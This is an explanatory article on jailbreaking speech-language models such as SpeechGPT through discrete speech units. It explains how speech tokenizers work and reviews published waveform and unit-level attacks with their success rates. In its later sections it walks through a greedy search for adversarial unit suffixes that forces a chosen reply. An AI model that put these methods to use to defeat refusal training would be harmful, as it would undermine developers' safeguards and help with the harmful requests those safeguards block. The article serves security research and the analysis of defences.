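# Adversarial attacks on speech-language models through discrete speech tokens

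## How speech becomes discrete units that a language model can read

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model uses an input designed to make the model misbehave. A speech-language model is a language model that accepts speech as input, so an attacker can manipulate sound as well as the characters and words used to attack a text-only chatbot.

In some speech-language models, a speech tokenizer converts a recording into a sequence of symbols from a small fixed vocabulary before the language model processes it. Each symbol, called a speech unit or discrete speech token, represents a short stretch of speech, often a fiftieth of a second. An attacker can search for a sequence of units that changes the model's behaviour, for example by making it comply with a request its developers trained it to decline. To attack through a microphone, the attacker also needs a sound that the tokenizer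 converts into those units. How hard that sound is to find depends a good deal on how the tokenizer makes units.

The idea of treating speech as a string of symbols is older than chatbots that accept spoken input. In *On Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio*, Lakhotia, Kharitonov and colleagues (2022) wanted language models for the many languages that have little written text. They built an encoder that turns speech into units, which they called "pseudo-text", a language model trained only on those units, and a synthesiser that turns units back into speech. A language model predicts the next item from a finite list. Speech is continuous and without boundaries, as Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) put it in *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens*, so the encoder converts it into units drawn from such a list.

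### From waveform to unit index

Suppose a speaker takes two seconds to say "Today is a sunny day." A microphone and converter record the air pressure 16,000 times a second, producing a list of 32,000 numbers. The numbers are called samples, and the whole list is called the waveform.

The most common encoder in this line of work is HuBERT (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021). Its first stage has seven convolutional layers, each of which slides a small filter along the signal in steps of 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 positions respectively. The steps multiply to 320, so HuBERT produces one vector for every 320 samples, or 20 milliseconds, a step called a frame. At 50 vectors per second, the two-second sentence becomes about 100 vectors. The filters overlap a little, so each vector at this stage depends on 400 samples, or 25 milliseconds of sound.

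A second stage, a transformer, mixes information between frames, so the vector for a frame in the middle of "sunny" also depends on the frames before and after it. In the BASE version of HuBERT, each vector has 768 numbers.

HuBERT's initial training uses no transcripts. The training procedure hides stretches of each recording, and the network learns to predict a label for each hidden frame from the surrounding sound. The labels come from clustering, which sorts similar frames into groups. In the first round, Hsu and colleagues sorted frames into 100 clusters using 39 conventional measurements of the spectrum. In the second, they sorted the network's own intermediate vectors into 500 clusters. To predict these labels, the network has to learn both what speech sounds like and which sounds tend to follow which, and its vectors end up grouping frames largely by speech sound.

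These vectors are still continuous, and a quantiser makes them discrete. The usual method is k-means clustering. One runs HuBERT over many hours of speech, collects the vectors from a chosen layer and asks the algorithm for K clusters. The algorithm assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre, moves every centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the centres settle. The final centres are the centroids, and the numbered list of them is the codebook. (This codebook is separate from the clusters that served as labels in HuBERT's training, although the method is the same.)

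From then on, a new vector x receives the index of the nearest centroid:

I(x) = argmin_i ||x − c_i||²

Here c_i is the i-th centroid and the double bars denote straight-line distance. The "argmin" picks the i that makes this distance smallest, and that index is the speech unit.

As a toy example of the rule in two dimensions, suppose the codebook has three centroids, c₁ = (1, 1), c₂ = (4, 1) and c₃ = (2, 4), and four frames arrive in order.

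| Frame | Vector x | Squared distance to c₁ | to c₂ | to c₃ | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.2, 1.5) | 0.29 | 8.09 | 6.89 | 1 |
| 2 | (2.3, 1.2) | 1.73 | 2.93 | 7.93 | 1 |
| 3 | (2.7, 1.2) | 2.93 | 1.73 | 8.33 | 2 |
| 4 | (2.2, 3.5) | 7.69 | 9.49 | 0.29 | 3 |

Frames 2 and 3 get different units even though they are only 0.4 apart, closer than frames 1 and 2, which are 1.14 apart and share a unit. The border between c₁ and c₂, at a first coordinate of 2.5, runs between frames 2 and 3. The codebook divides the space into regions called Voronoi cells, one per centroid. A vector's unit changes only when the vector crosses a border, so the gradient of the assignment is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show a gradient-based attacker which way to change the input.

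Codebook size is a design choice. Lakhotia and colleagues compared 50, 100 and 200 units. SpeechGPT, a speech-language model from Fudan University, has a larger codebook. Its model card, Hugging Face's *SpeechGPT* (2023), links to a multilingual HuBERT and to a k-means file whose name specifies layer 11 and 1,000 clusters. Identifying one of 1,000 entries takes 10 bits, so at 50 frames a second this tokenizer outputs at most 500 bits per second. The same audio stored as 32-bit samples takes 512,000 bits per second, and the language model never receives the detail that the tokenizer discards.

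### Merging repeated units

A vowel often lasts longer than 20 milliseconds, so the same index tends to appear several times in a row. Many systems collapse each run into a single unit. In *textless-lib*, a software library for this kind of work, Kharitonov, Copet and colleagues (2022) give the example of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 becoming 0, 1, 2. The toy frames above would likewise go from 1, 1, 2, 3 to 1, 2, 3. Merging makes the sequences shorter and easier to model, but it loses tempo because the merged sequence doesn't record how long each sound lasted.

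Another model card, Hugging Face's *mhubert-base*, includes an example that shows how much merging shortens a sequence. It lists the unmerged units that the same 1,000-cluster tokenizer assigns to one recording of read English. The first 17 frames, about a third of a second, are 991, 393, 946, 215, 215, 327, 487, 487, 219, 219, 522, 522, 975, 975, 975, 975 and 668. Merging reduces them to ten units. Later in the recording, two units last eight frames each, so merging reduces 16 frames, or 320 milliseconds, to two units.

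SpeechGPT merges adjacent duplicate units in its input. *SpeechGPT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes this step twice, once for the training data and once for the component that processes incoming speech. The unit strings on the model card are consistent with this. When a user typed "Today is a sunny day" and asked the model to read it aloud, the model produced 74 units, with no two adjacent units equal. The sequence 196, 166, 549, 822, 89, 194 occurs in the first third of the string and again near the end, most likely because it encodes the syllable "day", which the sentence contains twice.

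Merging also means that SpeechGPT's tokenizer never gives the language model the same unit twice in a row. A search that ignores this can return a unit sequence that no recording could produce.

### How SpeechGPT adds speech to a text model

SpeechGPT consists of the tokenizer just described, a language model and a unit vocoder. The language model is LLaMA, a text model from Meta. Zhang and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter version for their paper, but the public release has 7 billion parameters.

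A text model has a list of tokens and a matrix with one row per token. Each row, called an embedding, is the vector that enters the network when its token appears. Zhang and colleagues added K new tokens to the list, one for each speech unit, and K new rows to the matrix. They copied the old rows unchanged and filled the new ones with random numbers. The architecture then handles unit 661 like any other token. The model can take it as input after an English word and can also produce it as output, because the candidates for the next token come from the same enlarged list.

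At that point the new rows mean nothing, and training has to give them a meaning. It ran in three stages.

1. The model learned to continue speech. Zhang and colleagues converted 60,000 hours of unlabelled English audiobooks into units and trained the model to predict each unit u_i from the units before it, minimising −Σ log P(u_i | u_1, …, u_{i−1}). This is the ordinary training objective of a text model with units in place of words.
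2. It learned to connect units with text. The data were about 9 million pairs of unit sequence and transcript, worded as instructions to transcribe speech or to read text aloud, with an ordinary text-instruction dataset mixed in.
3. It learned to hold a spoken exchange, from 37,969 examples that contain an instruction and a response, each both as text and as units. For this stage Zhang and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights.

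The third stage trains SpeechGPT to do much of its work on a spoken instruction in text. The model receives the instruction as units, transcribes it, writes a reply in text, and then generates units for the spoken reply.

A unit vocoder is a network that generates a waveform from a sequence of speech units. SpeechGPT's vocoder derives from the one in *Speech Resynthesis from Discrete Disentangled Self-Supervised Representations* (Polyak, Adi and colleagues, 2021), which adapted an existing speech synthesiser called HiFi-GAN. A look-up table first replaces each unit with a learned vector. Further layers then expand the sequence from 50 vectors a second to 16,000 samples a second, filling in the detail. During training, separate networks called discriminators learn to distinguish the output from real recordings, while the generator learns to produce output that they classify as real. If the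 units have been merged, the system must also restore their lengths, and Kharitonov and colleagues describe a small extra model that predicts each unit's duration.

Units alone do not determine a voice, so Polyak and colleagues also gave their vocoder a coarse code for pitch and a vector that identifies the speaker. Zhang and colleagues report training a multi-speaker vocoder for SpeechGPT, which also takes a speaker vector. The model card offers a different vocoder for download, and its file name suggests that it was trained on LJ Speech, a dataset with a single speaker. Anyone repeating an experiment on SpeechGPT needs to know which of the two it used. The vocoder normally only produces the model's spoken replies, but it is also the obvious tool for an attacker who wants to turn a unit sequence into audio. That audio may not tokenize back to the same units.

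### What different tokenizers keep of words, voice and pitch

Clustering HuBERT features with k-means is one of several ways to turn speech into discrete units. The differences between these methods matter to an attacker, who can influence the language model only by changing the units the tokenizer produces.

Clustered self-supervised units preserve words better than the speaker's voice. Kharitonov and colleagues trained a small classifier to identify the speaker of a recording. It was right 99% of the time when given HuBERT's continuous vectors. When given units, it was right 11% of the time with a codebook of 50, 19% with 100, 29% with 200 and 48% with 500. The same group also turned units back into speech and ran a speech recogniser on the result. The recogniser got 24.2% of words wrong with 50 units, 13.5% with 100 and 7.9% with 200, against 2.2% for the original recordings. Larger codebooks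 therefore preserve more of both the words and the voice. SpeechGPT's 1,000 clusters are outside the range tested, but the trend suggests that its units carry a fair amount of information about the voice.

The best evidence on pitch comes from an experiment by Polyak and colleagues, who flattened the separate pitch code before synthesis and measured how many output frames then differed from the original in pitch or voicing. With HuBERT units on the LJ Speech recordings, 48% of frames differed, so much of the melody had depended on the separate code. With units from a VQ-VAE, a network that learns its units by training to reproduce the waveform, only 12% differed, because the units already contained the pitch. The tradeoff was lower intelligibility. On a dataset with many speakers, the word error rate after ordinary resynthesis was 19.8% for the VQ-VAE and 11.4% for HuBERT.

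Supervised semantic tokens come from an encoder trained on labelled data, often transcripts, so it learns directly to preserve the words. They often use a different quantiser too, such as finite scalar quantisation, which Guo and colleagues explain. This method has no centroids. It squeezes each coordinate of the vector into a limited range and rounds it to a whole number. With five levels in each of four dimensions, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible units, and the regions are boxes on a grid. *Comparing Unsupervised and Supervised Semantic Speech Tokens* (2025) reports that tokens of this type outperform k-means units at recognising children's speech and, unexpectedly, outperform the continuous vectors too. Supervised training aims at recognition, so this result is little evidence of how well the tokens preserve voice or pitch, which training on transcripts does not particularly encourage.

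*Discrete Audio Tokens* (Mousavi, Maimon and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of audio tokenizers, points out that "semantic" tokens are better described as phonetic, since they typically carry no meaning in the linguist's sense. A HuBERT unit, for example, is closer to a fragment of a vowel than to a word.

Codec tokens come from audio compression. A neural codec consists of an encoder, a quantiser and a decoder trained together so that the decoded sound matches the original, so its tokens must encode voice, pitch and background noise as well as the words. One codebook is seldom enough for this, so most codecs use residual quantisation, in which a second codebook quantises the error left by the first, a third quantises the error left by the second, and so on. In the toy example, frame 2 at (2.3, 1.2) received centroid (1, 1), and a second codebook would encode the remainder, (1.3,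 0.2). Each frame therefore yields a stack of tokens instead of the single token that a HuBERT tokenizer produces.

Hybrid designs try to combine the strengths of "acoustic" and "semantic" tokens. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued in *SpeechTokenizer* that existing tokens had not been designed for speech language models, and built a codec to suit them. Their codec and Mimi, another hybrid from 2024, are both trained to carry some of the phonetic information that a self-supervised model extracts. Because of such overlaps, Mousavi and colleagues consider the usual split between acoustic and semantic tokens inadequate, and sort tokenizers by architecture, quantiser and training method instead. The codec figures below are from the review by Guo and colleagues.

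| Tokenizer | Frames per second | Codebooks | Entries in each | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT units in SpeechGPT, before merging | 50 | 1 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Mimi (hybrid) | 12.5 | 8 | 2,048 | 1,100 |
| SpeechTokenizer (hybrid) | 50 | 8 | 1,024 | 4,000 |
| EnCodec (codec) | 75 | up to 32 | 1,024 | up to 24,000 |

A higher rate gives an attacker more tokens to choose, but the sound must then produce more of the chosen tokens correctly in every frame.

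### Models that skip the quantiser

A continuous-feature model also has an audio encoder, but it passes the encoder's vectors to the language model without quantising them. Usually a small connecting network first converts each vector to the size that the language model expects. Without a codebook, a slight change in the sound causes a slight change in what the language model receives. The 99% speaker accuracy on HuBERT's continuous vectors gives an idea of how much more information reaches the language model this way.

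The choice between continuous features and discrete tokens depends partly on what the model is for. *DASB* (2024), a benchmark for audio tokens, names SALMONN and Qwen's 2023 audio model as systems that favour continuous features because they have to understand speech in depth. Models that generate audio tend to use discrete tokens, since choosing from a list is easier to train than predicting exact numbers. A model can also take in continuous features and produce discrete tokens. A model that produces speech tokens is therefore not necessarily open to attack through them, because that depends on whether it also takes them as input.

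### Terms from security research

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or self-harm. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway.

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute how any small change to the input would alter the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and observe the outputs. SpeechGPT's developers have published its language model and point users to the matching tokenizer and vocoder files, so anyone who downloads these has white-box access to the whole system. Access can also be mixed, as when a public tokenizer feeds a private language model.

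Attack success rate is the share of attempts judged to have produced the forbidden behaviour. If an attacker tries 50 requests and a judge, human or automatic, decides that the model complied with 30, the rate is 60%. The figure means little without the rate for the same requests when there is no attack, because a model with weak refusal training complies with many of them anyway. This is a real concern with SpeechGPT, which Zhang and colleagues judged harmless, helpful and honest on the basis of sample dialogues. The closest thing to a refusal in the published dialogues is advice against deceiving one's parents.

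## What discrete units change for an attacker

Attacks on neural networks usually follow gradients. The attacker computes how each number in the input affects the output, moves every number slightly in the direction that helps the attack, and repeats. This works on a continuous-feature model. A quantiser interrupts the gradient, but it also gives the attacker a finite list of units to search. How useful that list is depends on whether the attacker can submit units directly or only sound.

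### A waveform attack with no quantiser in the way

Suppose an attacker wants a voice assistant to begin its reply with "Tomorrow will be sunny", whatever the user asked. The attacker takes a recording x, adds a small waveform δ, and looks for the δ that makes this target response most likely:

minimise L(x + δ) subject to |δ_s| ≤ ε for every sample s

L is the average of −log p over the tokens of the target response, and ε is the noise budget. At each step the attacker computes the gradient of L with respect to all the samples, moves δ a small step in the opposite direction, and clips any value of δ that exceeds the budget.

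Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Tokens Suffice*, ran a refined version of this attack, called TAGO, on three continuous-feature models whose weights they had. They added a penalty that discourages the model from ending its reply right after the target opening, and they worded the opening in each model's usual style. They also found that most of the gradient is concentrated in a few "audio tokens". In Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, a clip produced about 60 of these tokens on average, and the top 16% accounted for 90% of the gradient energy (the squared gradient, summed over samples and steps).

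Fang and colleagues' "audio tokens" are continuous vectors with no codebook entries, not discrete speech units. The front end of the audio encoder turns the waveform into a spectrogram and then into a shorter sequence of these vectors, each corresponding to a known stretch of the waveform. With a token retention ratio of 0.25, TAGO adds up the gradient energy in each stretch at every step, keeps the gradient for the quarter of stretches with the most energy, and sets the rest to zero. Because it selects again at each step, the finished perturbation can cover more than a quarter of the clip.

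The main test used 50 harmful requests, each in two synthetic voices, for a total of 100 clips. Qwen3-Omni complied with none of the unmodified clips. The attack succeeded on 87% of clips when it used all positions and 86% when it used a quarter of them. The sparse version needed more steps, an average of 323 compared with 257. Success fell to 67% with a tenth of the positions and 38% with a twentieth. Optimising the whole waveform first and pruning it afterwards succeeded only 1% of the time, so the attack has to be sparse from the start.

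The near-tie did not hold in every test. Keeping a quarter of the positions lowered success from 65% to 53% on Qwen2.5-Omni, and from 76.5% to 70% on Qwen3-Omni with 200 requests from another dataset, HarmBench. The perturbations are also not tiny. With ε = 0.1 (the loudest possible sample is 1), the sparse perturbation for Qwen3-Omni was about 21 decibels below the speech, or roughly a hundredth of its power.

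### A finite search space

SpeechGPT's tokenizer turns each second of audio, which has 16,000 adjustable numbers, into at most 50 units from a list of 1,000. Four seconds of speech gives 200 positions before repeated units are merged, which allows 1,000²⁰⁰ = 10⁶⁰⁰ sequences. Requiring neighbouring units to differ removes only about 18% of these. Four seconds of 16-bit audio allows about 10³⁰⁸⁰⁰⁰ recordings. The unit space is far smaller, but still too large for any computer to check more than a tiny fraction of it.

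Discrete units let an attacker list every way to replace one unit in a sequence. With a vocabulary of 1,000 units, a 200-unit sequence has at most 200 × 999 = 199,800 such replacements, and the attacker can score each one with a single run of the model. A greedy search needs only these scores, so it doesn't require gradients.

An attacker who edits the units directly also does not have to consider how loud a change is. Replacing a fragment of a vowel with a nearly identical one counts as one substitution, and so does replacing it with a hiss. The limit on added noise matters only when the attacker has to produce audio from the sequence, and some sequences cannot be turned into sound.

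### Why gradients stop at the quantiser

In a unit-based model, the waveform w determines a feature vector z, the quantiser replaces z with a unit, and the language model looks up that unit's embedding e. For one frame, the chain rule gives the gradient that a waveform attacker needs:

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂e · ∂e/∂z · ∂z/∂w

The first factor describes how the language model responds to a change in the embedding, and the third describes how the encoder responds to a change in the sound. Both are informative. The middle factor is the quantiser's derivative, which is zero inside a Voronoi cell and undefined on its border. The product is therefore zero for practically any recording, even if the attacker has every weight in the system.

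In the toy example, the first coordinate of frame 2 is 2.3, just below the border at 2.5. Moving it to 2.49 leaves the language model's input unchanged. At 2.51, the unit changes and the loss jumps.

The block stops the gradient only on the path back to the sound. The first factor, ∂L/∂e, still exists, so an attacker with the weights can use it to guess which replacement units might work. To change the sound, an attacker can substitute an artificial gradient for the missing factor or target the features instead of the units. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach because of the block. Its attack, T-SemAttack, changes a recording so that several encoders produce features as different as possible from the original ones.

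Continuous-feature models can also block gradients, because developers often compute the spectrogram with a library that doesn't track derivatives. Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026) point out this problem in *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, and they rewrote the spectrogram code for the models they attacked. Rewriting code cannot help with a quantiser, because its zero gradient follows from the definition of nearest-centroid assignment.

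A quantiser filters out a small perturbation when the vector is near the middle of its cell, but many vectors lie close to a border, where a small change can push them across and change the token. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise with the same energy as their attack, 56% of S3Tokenizer's tokens changed. Their optimised perturbation changed 99.9%. S3Tokenizer was among the encoders they had optimised against, so the 99.9% figure applies to an attacker who has the target tokenizer or a copy of it.

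Ordinary noise also does more harm to units than to continuous features. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (2025) compares the two, both extracted from HuBERT, as inputs to the same small language model. Units did consistently worse on two noisy datasets, one with varied accents and distant microphones and the other with background noise. Training accounts for part of this gap, since augmenting the training data raised the unit-based version's accuracy in recognising a speaker's intent from 57% to 66% but hardly changed the continuous version's.

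A quantiser that protects poorly against damage can still make it hard for an attacker to choose the units. T-SemAttack succeeds if a frame receives any wrong token, but an attacker who needs unit 549 in a particular frame must move that frame's vector into one cell out of 1,000. The attacker must also do the same for the neighbouring frames, whose vectors depend on much of the same sound.

### Sequences that natural speech never produces

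Speech sounds follow one another in limited ways, so natural recordings use only a small part of the 10⁶⁰⁰ possible sequences. An attacker's search can also return sequences that no speaker would produce. A model trained to refuse intelligible requests may not have been trained on anything similar, in which case its behavior on such input is an unintended result of its training.

An experiment on SpeechGPT fits this argument. In *Audio Jailbreak Attacks*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2025) optimised whole unit sequences to make the model reply affirmatively, with no spoken request in the input, and then converted the sequences into audio. These attacks succeeded 83% of the time on average, compared with 23% for the harmful requests read aloud. Combining the spoken request with optimised units gave 89%, so the request contributed rather little. But SpeechGPT's refusal training is weak, so the result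 is limited evidence of how a model with thorough refusal training would handle such input. The test was also small, with only ten questions in each of six categories.

The argument about unfamiliar inputs also applies to continuous-feature models, perhaps more strongly. SpeechGPT's language model can receive only one of 1,000 speech embeddings at a given position, all of which appeared in training, so only their order can be new. A continuous-feature model accepts any vector its encoder can produce, including vectors unlike any in its training data.

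### Submitting units and submitting sound

*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) notes that the form in which speech reaches the language model affects whether token-level or waveform-level attacks are feasible. Both are possible in principle against a unit-based model, but they require different access. An attacker with unit access can give the language model a list of unit indices directly, while one with sound access can only play or upload a recording, which the tokenizer converts into units.

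Ma and colleagues call their attack white-box, but their attacker has no access to weights or gradients. The attacker has the tokenizer, the unit vocoder and the prompt template, and can obtain the loss for any target response. That loss is hard to get from a chat service, which returns the reply it generated, not the probability of the target response. In practice, the attacker would need a copy of SpeechGPT or access to an unusual service that reports the loss.

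T-SemAttack assumes a much weaker attacker, who has a recording and some public encoders but knows nothing about the target's internals. The goal is also more modest, since the attacker only wants the target to misunderstand the speech. In TAGO, the attacker needs all of the target's weights but submits only audio.

A survey by Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, separates attacks that change the waveform from attacks that change internal representations, which include speech tokens and encoder outputs. It puts the attack by Ma and colleagues in the second group. This correctly describes where the search takes place, but a defender can't infer from it what the attacker has to submit, because Ma and colleagues turn their units back into audio before the final test.

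If an attack works only when the attacker can insert units directly, it threatens few people, because whoever can insert units usually runs the model. That person could already fine-tune the refusals away, write the first words of the model's reply, or use another model with no refusal training. Finding a unit sequence that works gives them almost no new ability.

The exceptions are systems that accept units from outside. A phone app might run the tokenizer locally and send the units to a server, since 500 bits per second takes much less bandwidth than a waveform. A user who modified the app could then send any sequence of units. Users might also be able to enter units as text. SpeechGPT keeps units and words in a single vocabulary, and its published examples write units as strings of characters. If a service built on such a model failed to strip those strings from typed messages, users could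 type units directly into the prompt. Both cases are hypothetical, and the obvious fix for both is to accept only audio and tokenize it on the server.

Sound access matters more because it allows an attack on somebody else's system. A recording in a video, phone call or voicemail can reach another person's assistant without the attacker having an account on it. Most people who worry about adversarial audio have this threat in mind, and a unit sequence poses that threat only if it survives conversion to sound and back.

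Unit-only experiments are still useful for measuring the worst case. SpeechGPT's language model receives recordings only as units, so any successful sound attack corresponds to a successful unit sequence, although a unit sequence that works may be impossible to produce with a recording. Ruling out every successful unit sequence would therefore rule out every sound attack, but no search covers the whole space, so a failed search is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

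### Do unit-based models keep more of the text model's safety?

The largest comparison available suggests that models that take speech units are, if anything, less vulnerable than those that take continuous features, even though units give an attacker a finite list of moves and a vocabulary shared with text. For *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 246 harmful requests in seven categories, such as misinformation and physical harm, and put them to 12 models both as text and as synthetic speech. Three of the models take speech units, seven take continuous features, and two are commercial systems from OpenAI and Google. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success for the attacker. Its verdicts matched human labels in 177 of 180 sampled cases.

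Peng and colleagues conclude from these results that discrete tokens may preserve the text model's safety better than continuous features do. They call unified token-based designs the most promising path to robust models. The table gives their figures for the ten open models under direct requests, with no further attack. The last column comes from a separate test of 455 spoken multiple-choice questions.

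| Model | Speech input | Underlying text model | Complied, text | Complied, speech | Spoken questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | units | LLaMA | 29.8% | 20.7% | 3.3% |
| Spirit LM | units | Llama-2-7B | 56.1% | 27.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-4-Voice | units | GLM-4-9B-Base | 18.7% | 19.5% or 26.4% | 52.5% |
| SALMONN | continuous | Vicuna-13B | 38.2% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | continuous | Qwen-7B | 6.9% | 7.3% | 44.2% |
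| LLaMA-Omni | continuous | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.6% | 58.9% | 27.3% |
| DiVA | continuous | LLaMA-3-8B | 5.3% | 7.7% | 36.0% |
| Freeze-Omni | continuous | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 9.8% | 13.0% | 30.8% |
| VITA-1.0 | continuous | Mixtral-8x7B | 12.6% | 41.5% | 29.9% |
| VITA-1.5 | continuous | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 14.6% | 71.2% |

The argument about architecture is based on three of these models. In LLaMA-Omni, compliance rises from 9.6% for text to 58.9% for speech. When Peng and colleagues plotted the model's internal representations, harmful and harmless spoken requests fell into one cluster. GLM-4-Voice, which uses one discrete unit for every 80 milliseconds of speech, has what they call nearly identical rates for text and speech, and its text and speech representations overlap. But Qwen2-Audio uses continuous features and has an even smaller gap between the two rates, which Peng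 and colleagues attribute to better alignment between speech and text in training.

The other figures give the claim little support. Five of the seven continuous-feature models have a gap of about three percentage points or less. The other two, LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0, account for nearly all of the apparent difference between the two designs. The paper also gives two values for GLM-4-Voice on spoken requests, 19.5% in one results table and 26.4% in several others. With the higher value, GLM-4-Voice's gap is almost eight points, more than double the gap of any of those five models.

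SpeechGPT and Spirit LM complied less often with speech than with text, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the models' poor performance on audio. The two models answered only 3.3% and 9.7% of the spoken questions correctly. A model that cannot understand a spoken question about the seasons is unlikely to give useful help with a spoken request for fraud, so the lower compliance probably doesn't reflect extra safety. That leaves GLM-4-Voice as the only competent unit-based model in the comparison.

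The models also differ in the text model they started from, their training data and the effort their developers put into safety. All three unit-based models started from base models with no instruction or refusal training, so the speech versions had little safety to inherit. A fair test would train the same text model twice on the same data, once with units and once with continuous features, and compare refusals. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* does roughly this for language understanding, so the design is feasible.

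Neither unit-based nor continuous-feature models held up better against every attack. One attack in *JALMBench* gives the model the request as text with a harmful word left out, and spells that word aloud in the audio. It succeeded at most 5.7% of the time on the three unit-based models, against 21% to 81% on the continuous-feature models. The attack only works if the model can combine spelled letters with typed text, so the low rates may reflect a failure to follow the input as well as better refusals. Another attack makes simple edits to the recording, such as changing the pitch or speed or adding noise. It succeeded 61% to 91% of the time on the unit-based models and 12% to 98% on the continuous-feature models. The strongest attack, a version of AdvWave in which GPT-4o rewrites the request until the target complies, reached 83% to 99.6% on the unit-based models and at least 96.7% on every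 continuous-feature model. Because this attack works by changing the words, its results show very little about units as an interface.

Peng and colleagues also ran a white-box version of AdvWave, which optimises the audio itself, on three models. It succeeded on 72.4% of requests with SpeechGPT, 82.9% with Qwen2-Audio and 88.2% with LLaMA-Omni. SpeechGPT had the lowest rate, but it is also the model least able to understand speech, so these results do not establish whether discrete units make a model easier or harder to attack.

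### Attacking text and audio together

Many speech-language models accept typed text alongside audio, so an attacker can optimise both. Researchers can also compare discrete and continuous attacks within a single model, which avoids the differences in training that complicate comparisons in *JALMBench*. Krishnan and colleagues did this with four continuous-feature models. The harmful request was in text, and the attacker could append a suffix of optimised text tokens, perturb an accompanying clip of speech or music, or do both at once. They optimised each attack on eight requests and tested it on 480 others.

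The discrete attack was consistently stronger than the waveform attack. A suffix of 16 text tokens alone succeeded 59% of the time on Qwen2.5-Omni and 91% on Qwen2-Audio. So an attack on a discrete input can often succeed even though no gradient can be applied to that input directly. However, text tokens aren't speech units, and the noise budget in this experiment was only 0.001. With a budget 100 times larger and each perturbation fitted to a single request, TAGO reached 65% on Qwen2.5-Omni through the waveform alone.

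Optimising text and audio together raised the success rate by a factor of 1.5 to 20 over a single-input attack. Against Gemma 3N, a small model from Google, text suffixes succeeded only 3% of the time and perturbed audio alone had little effect, but combining the two and using longer clips produced jailbreaks. Krishnan and colleagues also tried a faster version that optimises the text first, then the audio with the text fixed. It took between a sixth and a quarter of the computing time, and its success rate came within about ten percentage points of the joint attack's on average.

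Such an attack would be simpler to set up against a unit-based model. In SpeechGPT, a single discrete search could change both words and units. The attacker would not need a separate method for the audio, but would still need a way to deliver the units.

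## Searching for an adversarial unit sequence

A search over speech units needs a way to score a sequence and a rule for choosing the next one to try. The attacker usually keeps the units that the tokenizer produced for the spoken request, appends an adversarial suffix, and changes only the suffix.

### The objective

Let u stand for the units of the request, a = (a_1, …, a_n) for the n units of the suffix, and y = (y_1, …, y_T) for the text tokens of the target response. The attacker looks for the suffix that minimises

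L(a) = −(1/T) Σ_t log p(y_t | u, a, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

where each a_i is one of the K units in the codebook. The model's prompt template also affects the probabilities, but it stays the same throughout. L is the cross-entropy of the target response, the same loss as in the waveform attack, except that the attacker now picks entries from a list. A loss of 3 means that the model gives each target token a probability of about 5% (e⁻³) on a geometric average. A loss of 0.1 means about 90%.

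To compute this number, the attacker supplies the target text and runs the model once, without generating a reply. The run gives the probability of every token in the text.

*AdvWave* (Kang, Xu and Li, 2025) poses nearly the same problem in the first phase of its attack on SpeechGPT, which chooses the speech units. The second phase looks for a waveform that produces them. The paper's formula would allow any unit to change, but the search covers only a suffix. Kang, Xu and Li restrict it this way because attacks on text models do the same and because it avoids false successes. If the search could rewrite the request, it might turn a forbidden question into a harmless one, and the model's answer would then look like a jailbreak.

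Leaving the request intact makes the attack less stealthy. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) points out that anyone listening to an AdvWave attack can easily notice the malicious request before the suffix.

### Greedy search with loss values alone

Ma and colleagues start from a random suffix. At each position, they draw k candidate units and compute the loss for each one with the rest of the suffix unchanged. They keep the candidate with the lowest loss and move to the next position. The search continues until the loss and the model's reply indicate a jailbreak.

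Suppose the codebook has only four units and the suffix has two positions. The user has asked for a song, and the attacker wants the reply to be "Tomorrow will be sunny". For simplicity, the tokenizer doesn't merge repeated units. The table gives an invented loss for each of the 16 possible suffixes. A real attacker would have to run the model once to get each entry.

| | Second unit 1 | Second unit 2 | Second unit 3 | Second unit 4 |
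|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit 1 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| First unit 2 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| First unit 3 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| First unit 4 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

The random start is (2, 3), with a loss of 3.0.

1. The attacker varies the first position and leaves the second at 3. Units 1, 3 and 4 give losses of 2.6, 2.1 and 2.7. Unit 3 is best, so the suffix becomes (3, 3).
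2. The attacker varies the second position and leaves the first at 3. Units 1, 2 and 4 give 2.5, 3.2 and 1.6. Unit 4 is best, so the suffix becomes (3, 4), with a loss of 1.6.

These two steps make up one sweep. After one run of the model to score the starting suffix, the sweep took six more and raised the average probability of a target token from 5% to 20%.

A sweep over n positions with k candidates at each takes n × k runs. For 200 units and ten candidates, that is 2,000 runs, about 1% of the 199,800 needed to try every possible replacement. The paper by Ma and colleagues treats k as a setting but doesn't report its value.

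SpeechGPT also merges repeated units, so a careful search would reject any candidate that matches a neighbouring unit. For the first position, the left neighbour is the last unit of the request. Ma and colleagues do not describe such a check.

### Where a greedy search stalls

In the toy example, a second sweep finds nothing better than (3, 4). Changing the first unit gives a loss of 2.4, 2.8 or 2.3, and changing the second gives 2.5, 3.2 or 2.1. The table contains a much better suffix, (4, 1), with a loss of 0.4, but the attacker has to change both units to reach it, and either change alone raises the loss. A search that changes one unit at a time and accepts only improvements therefore stops at (3, 4), a local minimum.

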